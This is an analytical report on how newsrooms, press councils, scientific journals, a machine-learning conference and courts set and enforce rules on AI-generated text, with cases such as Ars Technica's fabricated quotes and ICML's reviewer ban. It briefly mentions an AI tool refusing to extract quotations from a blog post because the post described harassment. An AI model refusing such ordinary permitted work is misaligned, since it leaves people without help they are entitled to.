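On February 13, 2026, Ars Technica, a technology site owned by Condé Nast, published a story about an AI agent that had attacked an engineer, Scott Shambaugh, in a blog post after he rejected its code. Ars had not contacted Shambaugh. He found that the story attributed to his blog quotations he had never written, as he explained in a passage quoted by Techdirt. Ars took the story down two days later, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

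The reporter responsible, Benj Edwards, covered AI for the site. He said he had been working in bed with a fever and had tried an experimental AI tool to pull exact quotations out of Shambaugh's post. The tool refused because the post described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words in his notes and didn't check it against the original. Harrison Dupré reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Edwards had lost his job by the end of the month. Ars would not comment on the decision.

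Ars already had a written policy that banned publishing AI-generated material unless the site labeled it and presented it as a demonstration. Edwards said that humans had written the article and that he had always followed the ban on AI-generated articles. He could easily have thought the policy allowed him to use software to find quotations. The revised guidelines close that gap by barring staff from using AI to generate, extract or summarize anything they then attribute to a named source, even as a paraphrase.

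That rule is unusually precise, and it addresses a mistake other newsrooms have also made. *The New York Times* published an AI summary of Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him.

*Berlingske*, a Danish daily, had a similar accident in May 2026. Its guidelines allowed journalists to summarize with AI but not to produce articles with it. A journalist wanted a tool to summarize what experts had said in an earlier *Berlingske* article, but the tool never received that article and made up its answer. The paper published invented experts and quotations, then removed seven paragraphs, corrected two other quotations and suspended the journalist. The editor-in-chief, Tom Jensen, said the journalist had broken the rule against letting AI write articles and the rule that a journalist must process whatever a tool produces.

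The paper's owner, Berlingske Media, had given thought to the responsible use of AI. *From Automation to Transformation with AI-Tools* (2026), which appeared the same month as the suspension, draws on interviews about the subject with 14 people across the company's four titles. Still, a missing attachment turned a permitted use into a forbidden one. No rule about purposes would have caught this, because it could only be found by checking the output against the source.

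A year earlier the rival Danish paper *Politiken* had published a fact box with false claims about an author's books and prizes. Its editor-in-chief, Amalie Kestler, said someone had used an open AI tool instead of the paper's own, which draws on its archive, and nobody had checked the result. In its printed correction, however, the paper said the errors arose while it was testing its new archive-based tools, so readers could not have known from the correction that the problem was an unapproved tool. *Politiken* emailed all staff to say it was reviewing its guidelines.

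The Dutch edition of *Harper's Bazaar* was less open. Its article on the best books of 2024 got the plot of Thomas Heerma van Voss's novel wrong. He noticed the error, and ChatGPT gave him a similar description when he asked about the book. The magazine corrected the article and put it back online without answering his questions about AI. It did not admit using AI and breaching its own guidelines until the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked.

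People are good at detecting this kind of breach when an article gets their own words or books wrong, but they have to see the article. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) reports that Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelancer, had to alert Columbia University's journalism researchers to a write-up of their work that he suspected of containing AI errors. Peter Vandermeersch of the publisher Mediahuis later apologized for invented quotations, including some attributed to the CJR article's writer, who argued that blaming a chatbot provides little accountability.

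### Similar conduct under different rules

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* published an article on President Trump's tariffs by Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard economist who had used AI to condense his draft before submitting it. Pangram, an AI detector, rated the text 79% AI. The newspaper left the article online and added a note at the top, in which it explained what he had done and said that its code "specifically prohibits the use of AI in the writing process".

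Less than two weeks later, readers suspected that a chatbot had written an op-ed in *The Wall Street Journal* by the hedge fund billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller. Pangram rated it 100% AI. "Of course I used AI," Druckenmiller told the news site NOTUS, comparing it to using a calculator for math, but he denied that AI had written the whole piece. The paper's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended him. Gigot said it mattered whether the argument was the author's own and whether the author had the standing to make it, and that nobody could doubt this was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion.

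Gigot's argument is reasonable. Politicians and executives have long put their names to articles their staff wrote, and most readers want to know what Druckenmiller thinks about the Treasury, not how well he writes. If a human ghostwriter is acceptable, it isn't obvious why a chatbot isn't. The best answer is probably that a ghostwriter can push back when the argument is weak, while a chatbot will supply reasons its user never had. Editors can't tell whether a chatbot has done this. Gigot was relying on a relationship of many years, which a newspaper doesn't have with most people who send it op-eds.

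The *Journal* has a public page on how its newsroom uses AI but has published no guidelines for contributors, so Druckenmiller had none to breach. The *Financial Times* did have a written rule, and it told its readers that Hausmann had breached it. That disclosure was a clear effect of having the rule, but it came only after publication, and the rule did not stop Hausmann from using AI. It is not known whether he had read the rule.

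Are Media, the publisher of *Marie Claire Australia*, took a third position in July 2026, when it removed an article but said there had been no breach. The article, about the film of *The Odyssey*, included a paragraph plainly left over from a chatbot, which explained that a revised version "feels a little tighter and more magazine-style". Are Media told Crikey that the reporter had used AI to refine the wording and that its policy allowed this.

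The reporter and Hausmann both had AI rework their own drafts, but only Hausmann broke a rule. An organization can therefore avoid breaches by writing a permissive policy or none, and a count of known breaches makes the strictest outlets look worst. In some cases, outsiders also can't tell whether a rule was broken. *The Telegraph* printed a chatbot's suggestion for "two additional subheads" in a story about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, removed it and declined to comment. Its journalist may have broken a rule or just forgotten to delete a line.

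### Do punishments show that the policies bind?

After two German newspapers removed articles in June 2026, the media researcher Vera Katzenberger told the German international broadcaster DW that the affair showed newsrooms "take their own policies very seriously". In the more serious case, the Berlin paper *Tagesspiegel* stopped running columns by Stephan-Andreas Casdorff, its former publisher and editor-in-chief, after he had used AI to write them, according to DW's *Germany's media rocked by AI scandal* (2026). The paper said its guidelines were clear and binding on everyone. Casdorff apologized and said he should have disclosed his use of AI.

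Casdorff's case is better evidence for Katzenberger's view than the dismissal at Ars Technica. Newsrooms were firing people for invented quotations long before chatbots, so Ars might have dismissed Edwards without any AI policy. Casdorff's offense was using AI to help write his opinions without telling anyone, and the paper acted against him even though he was one of its best-known names. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* also deleted a guest article by Mario Voigt, the premier of the state of Thuringia, once it learned that he had used AI. Both papers took the rule seriously enough to enforce it against powerful people.

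But they acted after the rule had been broken, and in Voigt's case the paper said it had found out only after publication. Neither case shows how many colleagues had taken the rule seriously beforehand. Information about breaches that newsrooms caught themselves would help show that, but newsrooms seldom publish it.

A more cynical interpretation is that individuals are penalized after exposure, while the organization's choices go unexamined. The cases in the reading list fit this fairly well. The freelancer lost his client, while the executive who had approved the inserts without examining them apologized and stayed. CNET's management decided to publish AI drafts under a vague byline and later wrote rules that still permitted AI explainers. Its press office spoke of human editing mistakes but not of the decision to run the test.

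Some newsrooms did examine their own part in these failures. Bell named her own approval as one of the causes, and the *Sun-Times* changed who has to read what it buys. Ars Technica rewrote its rule, and several outlets tightened their checks on new writers. These changes make it more likely that someone will catch the next bad article, but they don't address why the bad article was attractive. At the *Sun-Times*, the reasons were a shortage of money and the supplement's low price.

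The cynical interpretation is strongest where the owner wants the AI text, because an owner who sets the rules can hardly break them. One AI-assisted writer now produces most of the business site Quartz, publishing more than 50 stories a day (Waugh, 2026, *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*). In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes per story, including any checking. Clickout Media dismissed staff at several gaming sites, filled the sites with AI-written casino stories, and gave a dismissed journalist's byline to an AI "ghost" reporter (Waugh, 2026, *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline*). The Belgian publisher of *Elle* used invented bylines for AI articles and called it a test. No journalist broke the company's rules in any of these cases.

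Staff can see such decisions but can do little about them through an AI policy. In 2023, journalists at Reviewed, a product review site owned by Gannett, noticed unbylined shopping articles that they believed AI had written. Gannett took the page down, republished the articles with a note that staff had not written them, and then removed the page again, according to Poynter (2023). In October 2026, journalists at two Ohio papers withheld their bylines for 14 days over an AI chatbot that the papers' owner was adding to stories (Editor and Publisher, *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines for 14 days over journalistic integrity concerns*).

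Owners can also weaken a rule, without changing it, by laying off the people who carry it out. McClatchy, which owns 30 American newspapers, made deep layoffs in September 2026 while embracing AI content. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* that the *Idaho Statesman* lost ten of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors. A requirement that an editor review every AI draft would now depend on one person there.

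Justin Brown, the owner of Brown Brothers Media, which runs sites such as VegOut and Space Daily, admitted that the company had published articles under contributors who did not exist, some with false credentials. In May 2026 the company stopped this practice and published editorial standards for its whole network. It later said that human editors reviewed every article. In September Futurism found that its sites still seemed to be publishing articles written entirely by AI, including personal essays signed by an "Editorial Team". The company reportedly stopped publishing after that report, and Google appeared to have begun suppressing its sites by then.

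## How have press councils ruled on AI?

An owner who wants AI text is unlikely to enforce a rule against it. A press council could, because it judges the publication rather than the employee, but councils have seldom ruled on AI. In at least three published rulings, two in Germany and one in France, a council found that an outlet had broken its code with AI-generated material. All three involved a misleading picture or an invented person. None of the councils described below seems to have ruled against an accurate text for lacking an AI label.

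### From pasta pictures to an invented mother

In 2023 the German magazine *Lisa* published a special issue with 99 pasta recipes. Software had generated both the recipes and the pictures of the dishes. That December the German Press Council reprimanded the magazine for not labeling the pictures, according to Deutscher Presserat's *Mit KI generierte Bilder müssen gekennzeichnet werden* (2023). The council applied guideline 2.2 of the Press Code, which requires editors to make symbolic illustrations recognizable as such, and decided that the unlabeled pictures misled readers. It found no breach in the recipes, because the code does not require editors to label AI-generated text.

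The guideline would apply equally to a stock photograph of a different carbonara, since it is not specific to AI. The label doesn't have to mention AI, so a reader who sees "symbolic picture" under a plate of pasta learns only that the picture doesn't show the dish made from the recipe.

The decision on the recipes is harder to accept, because most people who buy a recipe magazine assume that somebody has cooked the dishes. The council's published reasons deal only with labels, not with whether anyone had tested the 99 recipes. A reader who complained that a recipe didn't work might have had a better case under the section on care.

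On September 18, 2024, the council added a passage on AI to the code's preamble. It saw no need for now to require labels on AI text, because newsrooms are responsible whatever tools they use, according to Deutscher Presserat's *Redaktionen auch für KI-generierte Inhalte ethisch verantwortlich* (2024). The *Lisa* reprimand came nine months earlier, so the code evidently covered AI already. The new wording mainly stops editors from blaming software for mistakes when they answer to the council.

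In the Business Insider case of March 2026, the German site had published a first-person account of working from home with a small child under the name of an author who was actually an AI. The article said the experience had fulfilled her but also made her lonely. The council found a serious breach of the duty of care (section 2), as well as breaches of the duty to correct errors (section 3) and of truthfulness (section 1). It judged that such a case does great damage to the credibility of the media.

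Deutscher Presserat made its finding on corrections even though the editors had deleted the article. The council does not explain this part of the decision, but in December 2023 it had ruled similarly against the news site DERWESTEN.DE, which rewrote a false story without telling readers that the first version was wrong. Quietly deleting an article can leave its readers believing it. Newsrooms that discover AI text often take the page down, so this part of the ruling may affect editors more than the rest of it.

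The council treats made-up reporting in much the same way when nobody mentions AI. In December 2025 it reprimanded BILD.DE for making up details of a casino robbery, including statements by a security guard who did not exist, according to Deutscher Presserat's *Mehrere Rügen für Nahost-Berichterstattung*. In June 2026 it reprimanded the magazine *Das Neue Blatt* for a detailed and baseless report that Prince Harry and Meghan were divorcing. In both cases, as with Business Insider, the council found a breach of truthfulness, which it could do without investigating how the false statements had come about.

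AI has been a tiny part of the work of Germany's press council, the Deutscher Presserat. The council has issued more than 250 reprimands since December 2023, and none of the 18 it announced in June 2026 concerned AI.

#### The columnist who did exist

The council's approach works less well when the author is real and the facts are right. For example, the *Tagesspiegel* relieved Stephan-Andreas Casdorff of his duties over his AI-written columns, according to taz's *Nicht kenntlich gemacht* (2026). Under the council's reasoning, his use of AI is irrelevant, so the paper punished him for something that the Press Code does not clearly forbid. A complainant could still argue, by analogy with the Business Insider ruling, that a commentary under his name misled readers about who wrote it. It is hard to predict how the council would decide. *KI im Journalismus* (Fromm, 2026) describes German journalists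 as divided over whether the affair is a scandal at all.

Niewendick (2026), in *KI und die neuen Grenzen im Journalismus*, complains that the industry has no shared ethics for AI on the model of the Press Code, and that the council's latest annual report does not mention the subject. This is a little unfair, since the Press Code's preamble does cover AI, but he is right that it gives journalists hardly any guidance. One of his examples is a 500-page document that a chatbot can summarize in 30 seconds. A reporter who consults the Press Code will learn that the newsroom is responsible if the summary is wrong, but not whether she should have read the document herself.

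### The Telegraph's untraceable banker

IPSO, the British regulator, also applies the Editors' Code to all published content, however a newsroom produced it, according to its standards policy officer, Steigenberger, in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* Clause 1 requires publishers to take care not to print inaccurate or misleading information, including misleading attribution, which might cover an invented author. She admits that AI material can be difficult to spot, and invites complaints from readers who suspect it.

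An article that many readers thought was AI-generated tested this approach. On May 25, 2025, the *Telegraph* published an online article about a couple who earned £345,000 but could no longer afford five holidays because private school fees had risen. Several people complained to IPSO, which chose Ian Fraser, a freelance journalist, as lead complainant. Fraser did not believe that the family existed. The photographs were agency stock from 2012 and 2014, the couple had supposedly objected to paying their gardener another £15 a year, the dates of their moves between countries did not fit, and he could find no trace of them online.

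The *Telegraph* removed the article after seven hours. Twenty-four days after publication it apologized, saying the pictures did not show the family and it could not verify the details. It denied that anyone had used AI. The paper told IPSO that the apology had taken so long because it had interviewed nine people for an internal investigation. But it would not say how the article came to be published, citing confidentiality, and argued that the apology was a sufficient remedy.

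The explanation came from the trade press. Tobitt reports in *Telegraph declines to tell regulator how fake banker story got published* that a real journalist wrote the story after a phone interview with a man who gave a false name and apparently deceived the journalist. A public relations agent for a financial planning firm had arranged the call, and the story cited the firm's research on school fees.

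IPSO upheld the complaint under Clause 1 in *02104-25 Fraser v Telegraph.co.uk* (2026) without knowing any of this. It reasoned that publishers must be able to demonstrate what they did to avoid inaccuracy. The *Telegraph* had offered no evidence of adequate checks and within hours had been unable to stand by the story, so IPSO found a serious failure to take care. The article was wrong on at least two points, the pictures and the gardener's pay, which the paper blamed on a subeditor. Nothing corroborated the rest, so IPSO treated the whole article as significantly inaccurate. A correction could not repair it because the paper didn't know which other details were false. IPSO instead ordered the *Telegraph* to publish the ruling as a separate article, linked from the top half of its homepage for 24 hours.

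The case shows the practical advantage of ignoring whether AI was used. IPSO had only the *Telegraph*'s word that AI was not involved, and did not need to check. If the complaint had been about a missing AI label, the outcome would have depended on a fact that only the *Telegraph* knew.

IPSO's reasoning about care could also help against careless use of AI. Nearly every newsroom AI policy promises human review, and a paper that prints a chatbot's invented quotation might have to show IPSO what that review involved. The *Telegraph* refused to answer, and IPSO still ruled against it. But a publisher has to give this account only after a reader spots something that looks false. The process was also slow. IPSO received the complaint on May 26, 2025, and concluded it on February 12, 2026.

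### Councils in five countries, and one in Flanders

The table includes Fraser's complaint because the public suspected AI, although a human wrote the article. The table leaves out the Danish, Finnish, Norwegian and Dutch councils, which may also have ruled on AI.

| Council | Approach that bears on AI | Rulings on AI |
|---|---|---|
| German Press Council | Editors answer for all content; AI pictures need a mark, AI text does not | At least two reprimands, in 2023 and 2026 |
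| IPSO (UK) | The existing code applies, whatever the tool | *Fraser v Telegraph*, 2026, in which AI was only a suspicion |
| CDJM (France) | No realistic AI images that could mislead; tell audiences about other AI visuals | One by July 2025, its first |
| Swiss Press Council | AI guide from early 2024, now under revision | None by the end of 2025, and no complaints |
| Austrian Press Council | Papers answer for freelancers and guest writers | None among the 2025 cases that its annual report describes |
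| Flemish council (Belgium) | AI guideline since 2023; editors-in-chief are ultimately responsible | None apparent |

The French council, the Conseil de déontologie journalistique et de médiation (CDJM), is stricter about pictures than the German one. *First opinion of the Council for Journalistic Ethics and Mediation* (Blocman, 2025) describes its first decision on AI. The gaming site Jeuxvideo.com had reported on a survey about young people's punctuality that it claimed would have driven Steve Jobs, the late co-founder of Apple, mad. It illustrated the article with an AI-generated image of Jobs, his face contorted in anger. A reader complained in March 2025. The editors added the notice "Image generated by AI" after the council emailed them.

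In Germany, that notice would probably have been enough if it had been there from the start. The CDJM still found a breach of accuracy, arguing that many readers may miss a caption or credit and that editors should prefer the work of real photographers. In July 2023 it had already recommended that journalists avoid AI images realistic enough to mislead, except in stories about such fakes. It dismissed the complaint that the picture offended Jobs's dignity.

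Few readers probably thought that Jobs, who died in 2011, had reacted to the survey, but many could have mistaken the image for an old photograph of him in a rage. Blocman mentions no evidence for the council's claim that readers overlook captions, though it is plausible. The case is also a rare documented example of a change in conduct, because the editors labeled the picture after a single email, months before the ruling. The ruling does not show whether they stopped using such pictures.

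In Belgium, reporters found far more AI text than any council has judged. In 2025, fact-checkers at VRT NWS, the Flemish public broadcaster's news service, found that more than half of the articles on *Elle*'s website over three months were partly or fully AI-generated, according to The Brussels Times' *Flemish broadcaster discovers massive AI use in popular magazines*. Most carried the name of Marta Peeters or Sophie Vermeulen. At *Psychologies*, another magazine from the same publisher, a writer called Femke had supposedly written 44 of June's 46 online articles. journalist.be's *De impact van generatieve AI op het journalistieke beroep* (2025), a report from the Flemish journalists' association, puts the total number of AI articles across the publisher's magazines in the hundreds. It adds that two of the named writers were fictitious, with AI-generated portraits and invented biographies,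 and that readers were not told about the use of AI.

The Flemish council could have applied its 2023 guideline on AI, which journalist.be (2024) reports puts responsibility on newsrooms and ultimately on their editors-in-chief. The council seems not to have ruled on *Elle*, perhaps because nobody complained or because a ruling seemed pointless once the broadcaster had exposed the scheme. In Germany, by contrast, a single article by an invented author led to a reprimand.

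### Should codes require a label on AI text?

A press council can require honesty about how an article was produced even if it doesn't consider the use of AI. In 2025, the Austrian Press Council (Österreichischer Presserat) found that *Kurier*'s composite interview with Clint Eastwood breached its accuracy rule. The editor-in-chief said that none of the quotations was invented, but the council held that the paper should have made clear to readers that the interview was a compilation.

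A column that a chatbot wrote and a columnist signed fits that description fairly well. But the analogy is weak in one respect, because everyone knows what an interview is, while people disagree about what a byline implies, as the Druckenmiller op-ed showed. A council that condemned an AI-written column under a general accuracy rule would be setting a standard for bylines and punishing a breach of it at the same time, which is a good reason to write the rule down beforehand.

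However, labeling every text that involved AI would be a poor rule. A council would struggle, as newsrooms do, to decide how much AI help requires a label, and it would have to rely on publishers to admit using AI. Labels might put readers off honest papers, while papers that hid their use of AI would look more trustworthy than they were. And if the CDJM is right that many readers miss a caption under a picture, they will also miss a line at the foot of an article.

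The best argument for a specific duty to label AI-written articles concerns cases that have already come to light. Suppose an editor admitted that a chatbot had written all her paper's local council reports for a year under the names of real reporters, and that every fact was correct. Under the German Press Council's present approach, readers would probably have no valid complaint, though most people would want to have known. With a labeling rule, the Press Council could say that this was wrong, and reporters would know beforehand what to do.

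A narrower duty looks more workable than a general one. A code could forbid bylines for people who don't exist, and require disclosure where AI has written a text that claims to give a named person's experience or opinion. These cases have caused most of the trouble, and they involve a fairly clear untruth. Each paper would still set its own policy for routine news reports. The councils may not have the choice for long, as German broadcasters have already drawn up joint labeling guidelines to meet new EU transparency duties. ARD's *Öffentlich-rechtliche und private Medien stellen gemeinsame Leitlinien für KI-Kennzeichnung vor* announced the guidelines in December 2026.

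### Complaints about something readers cannot see

The Swiss Press Council had never received a complaint about improper use of AI when it wrote its report on 2025, according to Schweizer Presserat. Swiss journalists may be using AI properly, or readers may not know when it is used. Hardly any of the articles with AI text in the American newspaper audit carried a label, and a Swiss reader of a similar unlabeled article would have had no reason to complain.

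The cases that reached a press council had a visible flaw. The *Telegraph* used pictures that Fraser could trace to an agency, Clint Eastwood publicly disputed the interview in *Kurier*, and Jeuxvideo.com showed a dead man in a pose that raised questions. It also helped that Fraser was a journalist who knew where to look. Readers would find no such clue in an accurate report of a town council meeting drafted by a chatbot. They could run the article through an AI detector, but in Germany a high score for a text would not show a breach of the press code, and a complainant to IPSO would still have to identify something inaccurate or misleading.

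Councils have occasionally been able to tell from the published text how an article was produced. In June 2026 the German council found clear signs that the *Berliner Zeitung* had recycled a 2023 article on a ceasefire in Ukraine. A quotation from a Russian army spokesman was almost identical to one from 2023, but it left out a reference to January 6 that would have revealed the reuse. The council could compare the two quotations, but a chatbot's draft usually leaves no published original to compare against.

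Complaint deadlines add to the problem when AI use comes to light late. Switzerland now gives most readers 20 days to complain. If that limit had applied to *Elle*, readers who learned about its invented authors from the broadcaster's investigation in the summer would have been too late to complain about the articles from March and April.

A council could look for AI text on its own initiative, as Serbia's monitors do for other breaches, but it would have to rely on AI detectors and risk false accusations. Building on the *Telegraph* ruling would be less drastic. When a complaint raises a reasonable suspicion of AI use, a council could ask for the publisher's records of how the article was produced and count a refusal against the publisher.

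That would work only if the code made the use of AI relevant. Where it doesn't, readers have no grounds for complaint, and the council gets no cases that might show its code needs changing. The Swiss council, however, decided in the autumn of 2025 to revise its AI guide without waiting for complaints, because the technology was developing so quickly.

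## Do professions with stronger sanctions keep to their AI rules?

A press council can embarrass a newspaper, but it cannot stop anyone from working as a journalist. Scientific journals can reject or retract papers, and judges can fine or suspend lawyers. If weak penalties explain why codes have so little visible effect in journalism, AI rules should work better in science and law. The evidence supports this only modestly. At one scientific conference, a ban on AI backed by a heavy penalty clearly reduced its use, though more than a fifth of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted breaking it. Journals' disclosure rules seem to have achieved very little, and court cases over AI-invented citations have multiplied.

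### Journals that ask authors to declare AI

Most leading journals let authors use AI to improve their writing as long as they say so in the paper. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals from the top quarter of their fields. In January 2025, 3,556 of these required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it and two allowed it without disclosure. He and Bu found no policy for the other 1,529.

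To estimate how much AI writing the journals published, He and Bu analyzed the abstracts of 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. Chatbots use some adjectives far more often than scientists do. Suppose an adjective appears in 1% of human abstracts, 11% of AI abstracts and 3% of all abstracts from a given month. A mixture of 80% human and 20% AI text would produce that 3%. He and Bu found the mixture that best fitted all the adjectives at once. This method estimates the share of AI text in a large group of papers, but it cannot show whether a particular author used AI.

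The estimated share of AI text rose sharply from 2023, as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. Three other methods gave similar trends, though the agreement was weakest for the one commercial AI detector among them.

This is weaker evidence against the policies than the title suggests. Nearly all the journals that permit AI allow it for writing and editing, so its use could grow even if every author complied. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so they counted a journal that wrote one in late 2024 as having a policy throughout. And many authors draft a paper before they choose a journal, or send it to a second journal when the first rejects it, so one journal's rules have little chance to affect the writing.

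Disclosure is a fairer test because it is what the journals asked for. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 (0.1%) whose authors disclosed using AI to help with the writing. The rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, when the estimated share of AI text was about 40 times as high. Disclosure was similarly rare in the American newspaper audit, where few newspapers had a public AI policy. The two studies' methods are too different for a close comparison, but the journals' rules seem to have made little difference.

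About two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy, but 70% of the journals had one, so the figure doesn't count in the policies' favor. With only 76 papers, it can't support much of a conclusion either way.

He and Bu suggest several reasons why authors don't disclose AI use. Some don't know the rules, and others are unsure how much AI help they must report. Others may fear that reviewers will think less of the work, a risk they can almost entirely avoid by not disclosing. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) put this explanation in its headline. A few journals ask for the declaration in a cover letter or submission form, which outsiders can't see, so the true disclosure rate is probably somewhat higher. Glynn, a critic of the study's conclusions whom Bradford interviewed for *The Scientist*, wants publishers to drop vague exemptions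 for "light editing" and to retract papers faster when AI misuse is clear.

Faster retraction would help most where the misuse is visible on the page, as with invented references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports that the share of papers citing at least one work that doesn't exist has grown by between 2 and 23 percentage points, depending on the collection of papers. The invented references are spread thinly over many papers, which looks more like widespread carelessness than organized fraud. In May 2026 arXiv, the largest host of scientific papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, said it would ban authors for a year over invented references or other obvious AI output, according to Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026). Anyone can look up a reference. ICLR, a machine learning conference, said it would reject papers with extensive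 undisclosed AI use, which is harder to enforce because the conference has to establish who, or what, wrote the text.

### A conference that caught 506 of its own reviewers

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in its field, received 24,661 papers for its July 2026 meeting and had nearly 18,000 researchers to review them. It set two rules for reviewers. One banned chatbots entirely, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their own prose, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Reviewers stated a preference beforehand, and the ban applied only to those who chose it or said they would accept either rule.

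In March 2026 the organizers announced that 506 reviewers had broken the ban in 795 reviews, about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews it covered (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They had marked the papers so that the marks could reveal when a reviewer had given one to a chatbot and copied out the answer, and a person checked every suspicious review. They put the chance of even one false accusation at about one in 10,000. The check mainly caught careless reviewers, because it was easy to get around and the method was public for almost the whole review period.

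Many ICML reviewers must review other people's papers in return for submitting their own. ICML rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 such reviewers who had broken its AI rule. This was a harsh penalty, since a paper may represent many months of work, and it also fell on co-authors who may have done nothing wrong. The other 108 reviewers who broke the rule had no submission at stake and lost less. The organizers deleted all the offending reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool for breaking the rule in more than half of their reviews.

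#### How many did they miss?

After reviewing ended, Kim, Deng and colleagues anonymously surveyed reviewers whom the conference had not caught breaking the ban (*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). Of the 732 respondents who had worked under the ban, 165 (22.5%) said they had used a chatbot anyway. If the same share of all the roughly 11,000 reviewers under the ban did so, about 2,500 broke it without being caught, and the conference caught about one offender in six.

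The real figure could be much lower. Kim and colleagues ran a sample of reviews through the AI detector Pangram, which classified only about half of those under the ban as entirely human-written. Some of the rest may have come from reviewers who used a grammar checker, which the ban tolerated, but probably not all of them did.

Reviewers under the looser rule broke it more often. Of 425 respondents, 155 (36.5%) reported at least one forbidden use, such as asking a chatbot for a paper's weaknesses. These reviewers were already keener on AI, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule, but their rule was also harder to follow. It allowed them to ask a chatbot to explain a proof but didn't cover asking whether the proof was right. Respondents gave workload, lack of time and uncertainty about the limits as their main reasons for inappropriate use. Two months later, one in ten reviewers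 could not say which rule they had been under, although the conference had put a reminder on every paper.

#### Did the ban change anything?

ICML also ran an experiment, which is the best evidence so far that a written AI rule can change what people do at work. The organizers took reviewers who were willing to accept either rule and randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the looser rule. Kim and colleagues then ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram, which classified 48.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the looser rule. Because the assignment was random, a gap that wide is very unlikely to come from chance or from differences in the reviewers' character.

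So the ban changed perhaps one review in eight. In the 2018 experiment on software developers, reading a code of ethics made no detectable difference, but the participants were answering questions about an imaginary job. ICML's reviewers were doing real work under a specific prohibition, and many risked losing a paper if they broke it.

Kim and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the promise from that of the penalty, because reviewers under the ban faced both. Of the non-users who explained their choice, 62% mentioned complying with the policy, but they may have done so out of respect for the rule or fear of the consequences. ICML could test this at its next meeting by telling a random half of the reviewers about the check in detail and reminding the other half only of their promise. If both groups used AI equally often, that would mean fear of being caught has little effect.

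The ban barely affected what the authors of the papers received. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers that it had switched at random to the ban and 26.5% of those it had left under the looser rule, and the average scores were almost identical. Reviews under the looser rule were about 7% longer. (Several of the researchers had organized the conference, so they were studying their own policy, but they had no reason to exaggerate how many reviewers ignored it.)

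Some respondents argued that unenforceable restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". They were wrong about the bad actors, 398 of whom lost their papers, but partly right about the honest reviewers. About three-quarters of the reviewers who used AI said it saved them time, and reviewers who obeyed the ban gave up that benefit.

### Lawyers and the cases that never happened

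Lawyers have the oldest and strictest enforcement system of the three groups. In 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest organization of American lawyers, published Formal Opinion 512, which applies lawyers' existing duties, such as competence, confidentiality and honesty toward the court, to generative AI. Under the opinion, managing lawyers should set clear AI policies for their firms. How carefully a lawyer must check AI output depends on the tool and the task, according to a summary by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

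The ABA is a voluntary association, and its Opinion 512, like the SPJ code, doesn't bind anyone by itself. But state bars and courts have binding rules on the same subjects. A lawyer who signs a filing in federal court is responsible for what it says, even if another person or an AI tool drafted it, and a judge can punish her directly.

*Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, made the problem famous. His lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side couldn't find them, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The programmer Willison (2025) recalls thinking at the time that the story would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake.

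#### A count that keeps rising

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a public database of court decisions from around the world in which someone relied on material that AI had invented. It held 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 1,455 on May 17, 2026 (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). By October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) was citing a tracker, apparently the same one, with 2,203 cases, 1,264 of them from 2026.

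Many of these entries do not concern lawyers. Vaquill downloaded the data on October 12, 2026 and found 1,492 American cases. Of these, 885 involved only people who were representing themselves, whom the bar cannot discipline because they have no license to lose. Lawyers appeared in 587 cases, with 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Courts do not always impose a penalty. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 lawyers' cases and a professional sanction in 116. The median amount was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204, in an Oregon case where the lawyers had deleted the fake cases from their filing but left the legal claims that rested on them. These amounts include both fines and orders to pay the other side's costs.

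The heaviest penalties have grown. Colorado suspended a lawyer as early as 2023, after he falsely blamed an intern, but in June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers for six months and fined them $2,500 each. Another federal judge ended a case over false AI citations and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opponents who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In Ontario a lawyer had to pay C$31,150 in costs to the profession's regulator, which an expert called the highest figure in Canada (Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026)). The typical penalty has changed much less. The median of $3,000 is below the $5,000 in *Mata*, and AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that one judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and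 ordered him to take a three-hour course, even though the judge had said that ignorance was no longer an excuse.

The count has not fallen even though the largest penalties have grown. Some judges have concluded that smaller penalties are not enough. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, quote one ruling that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct".

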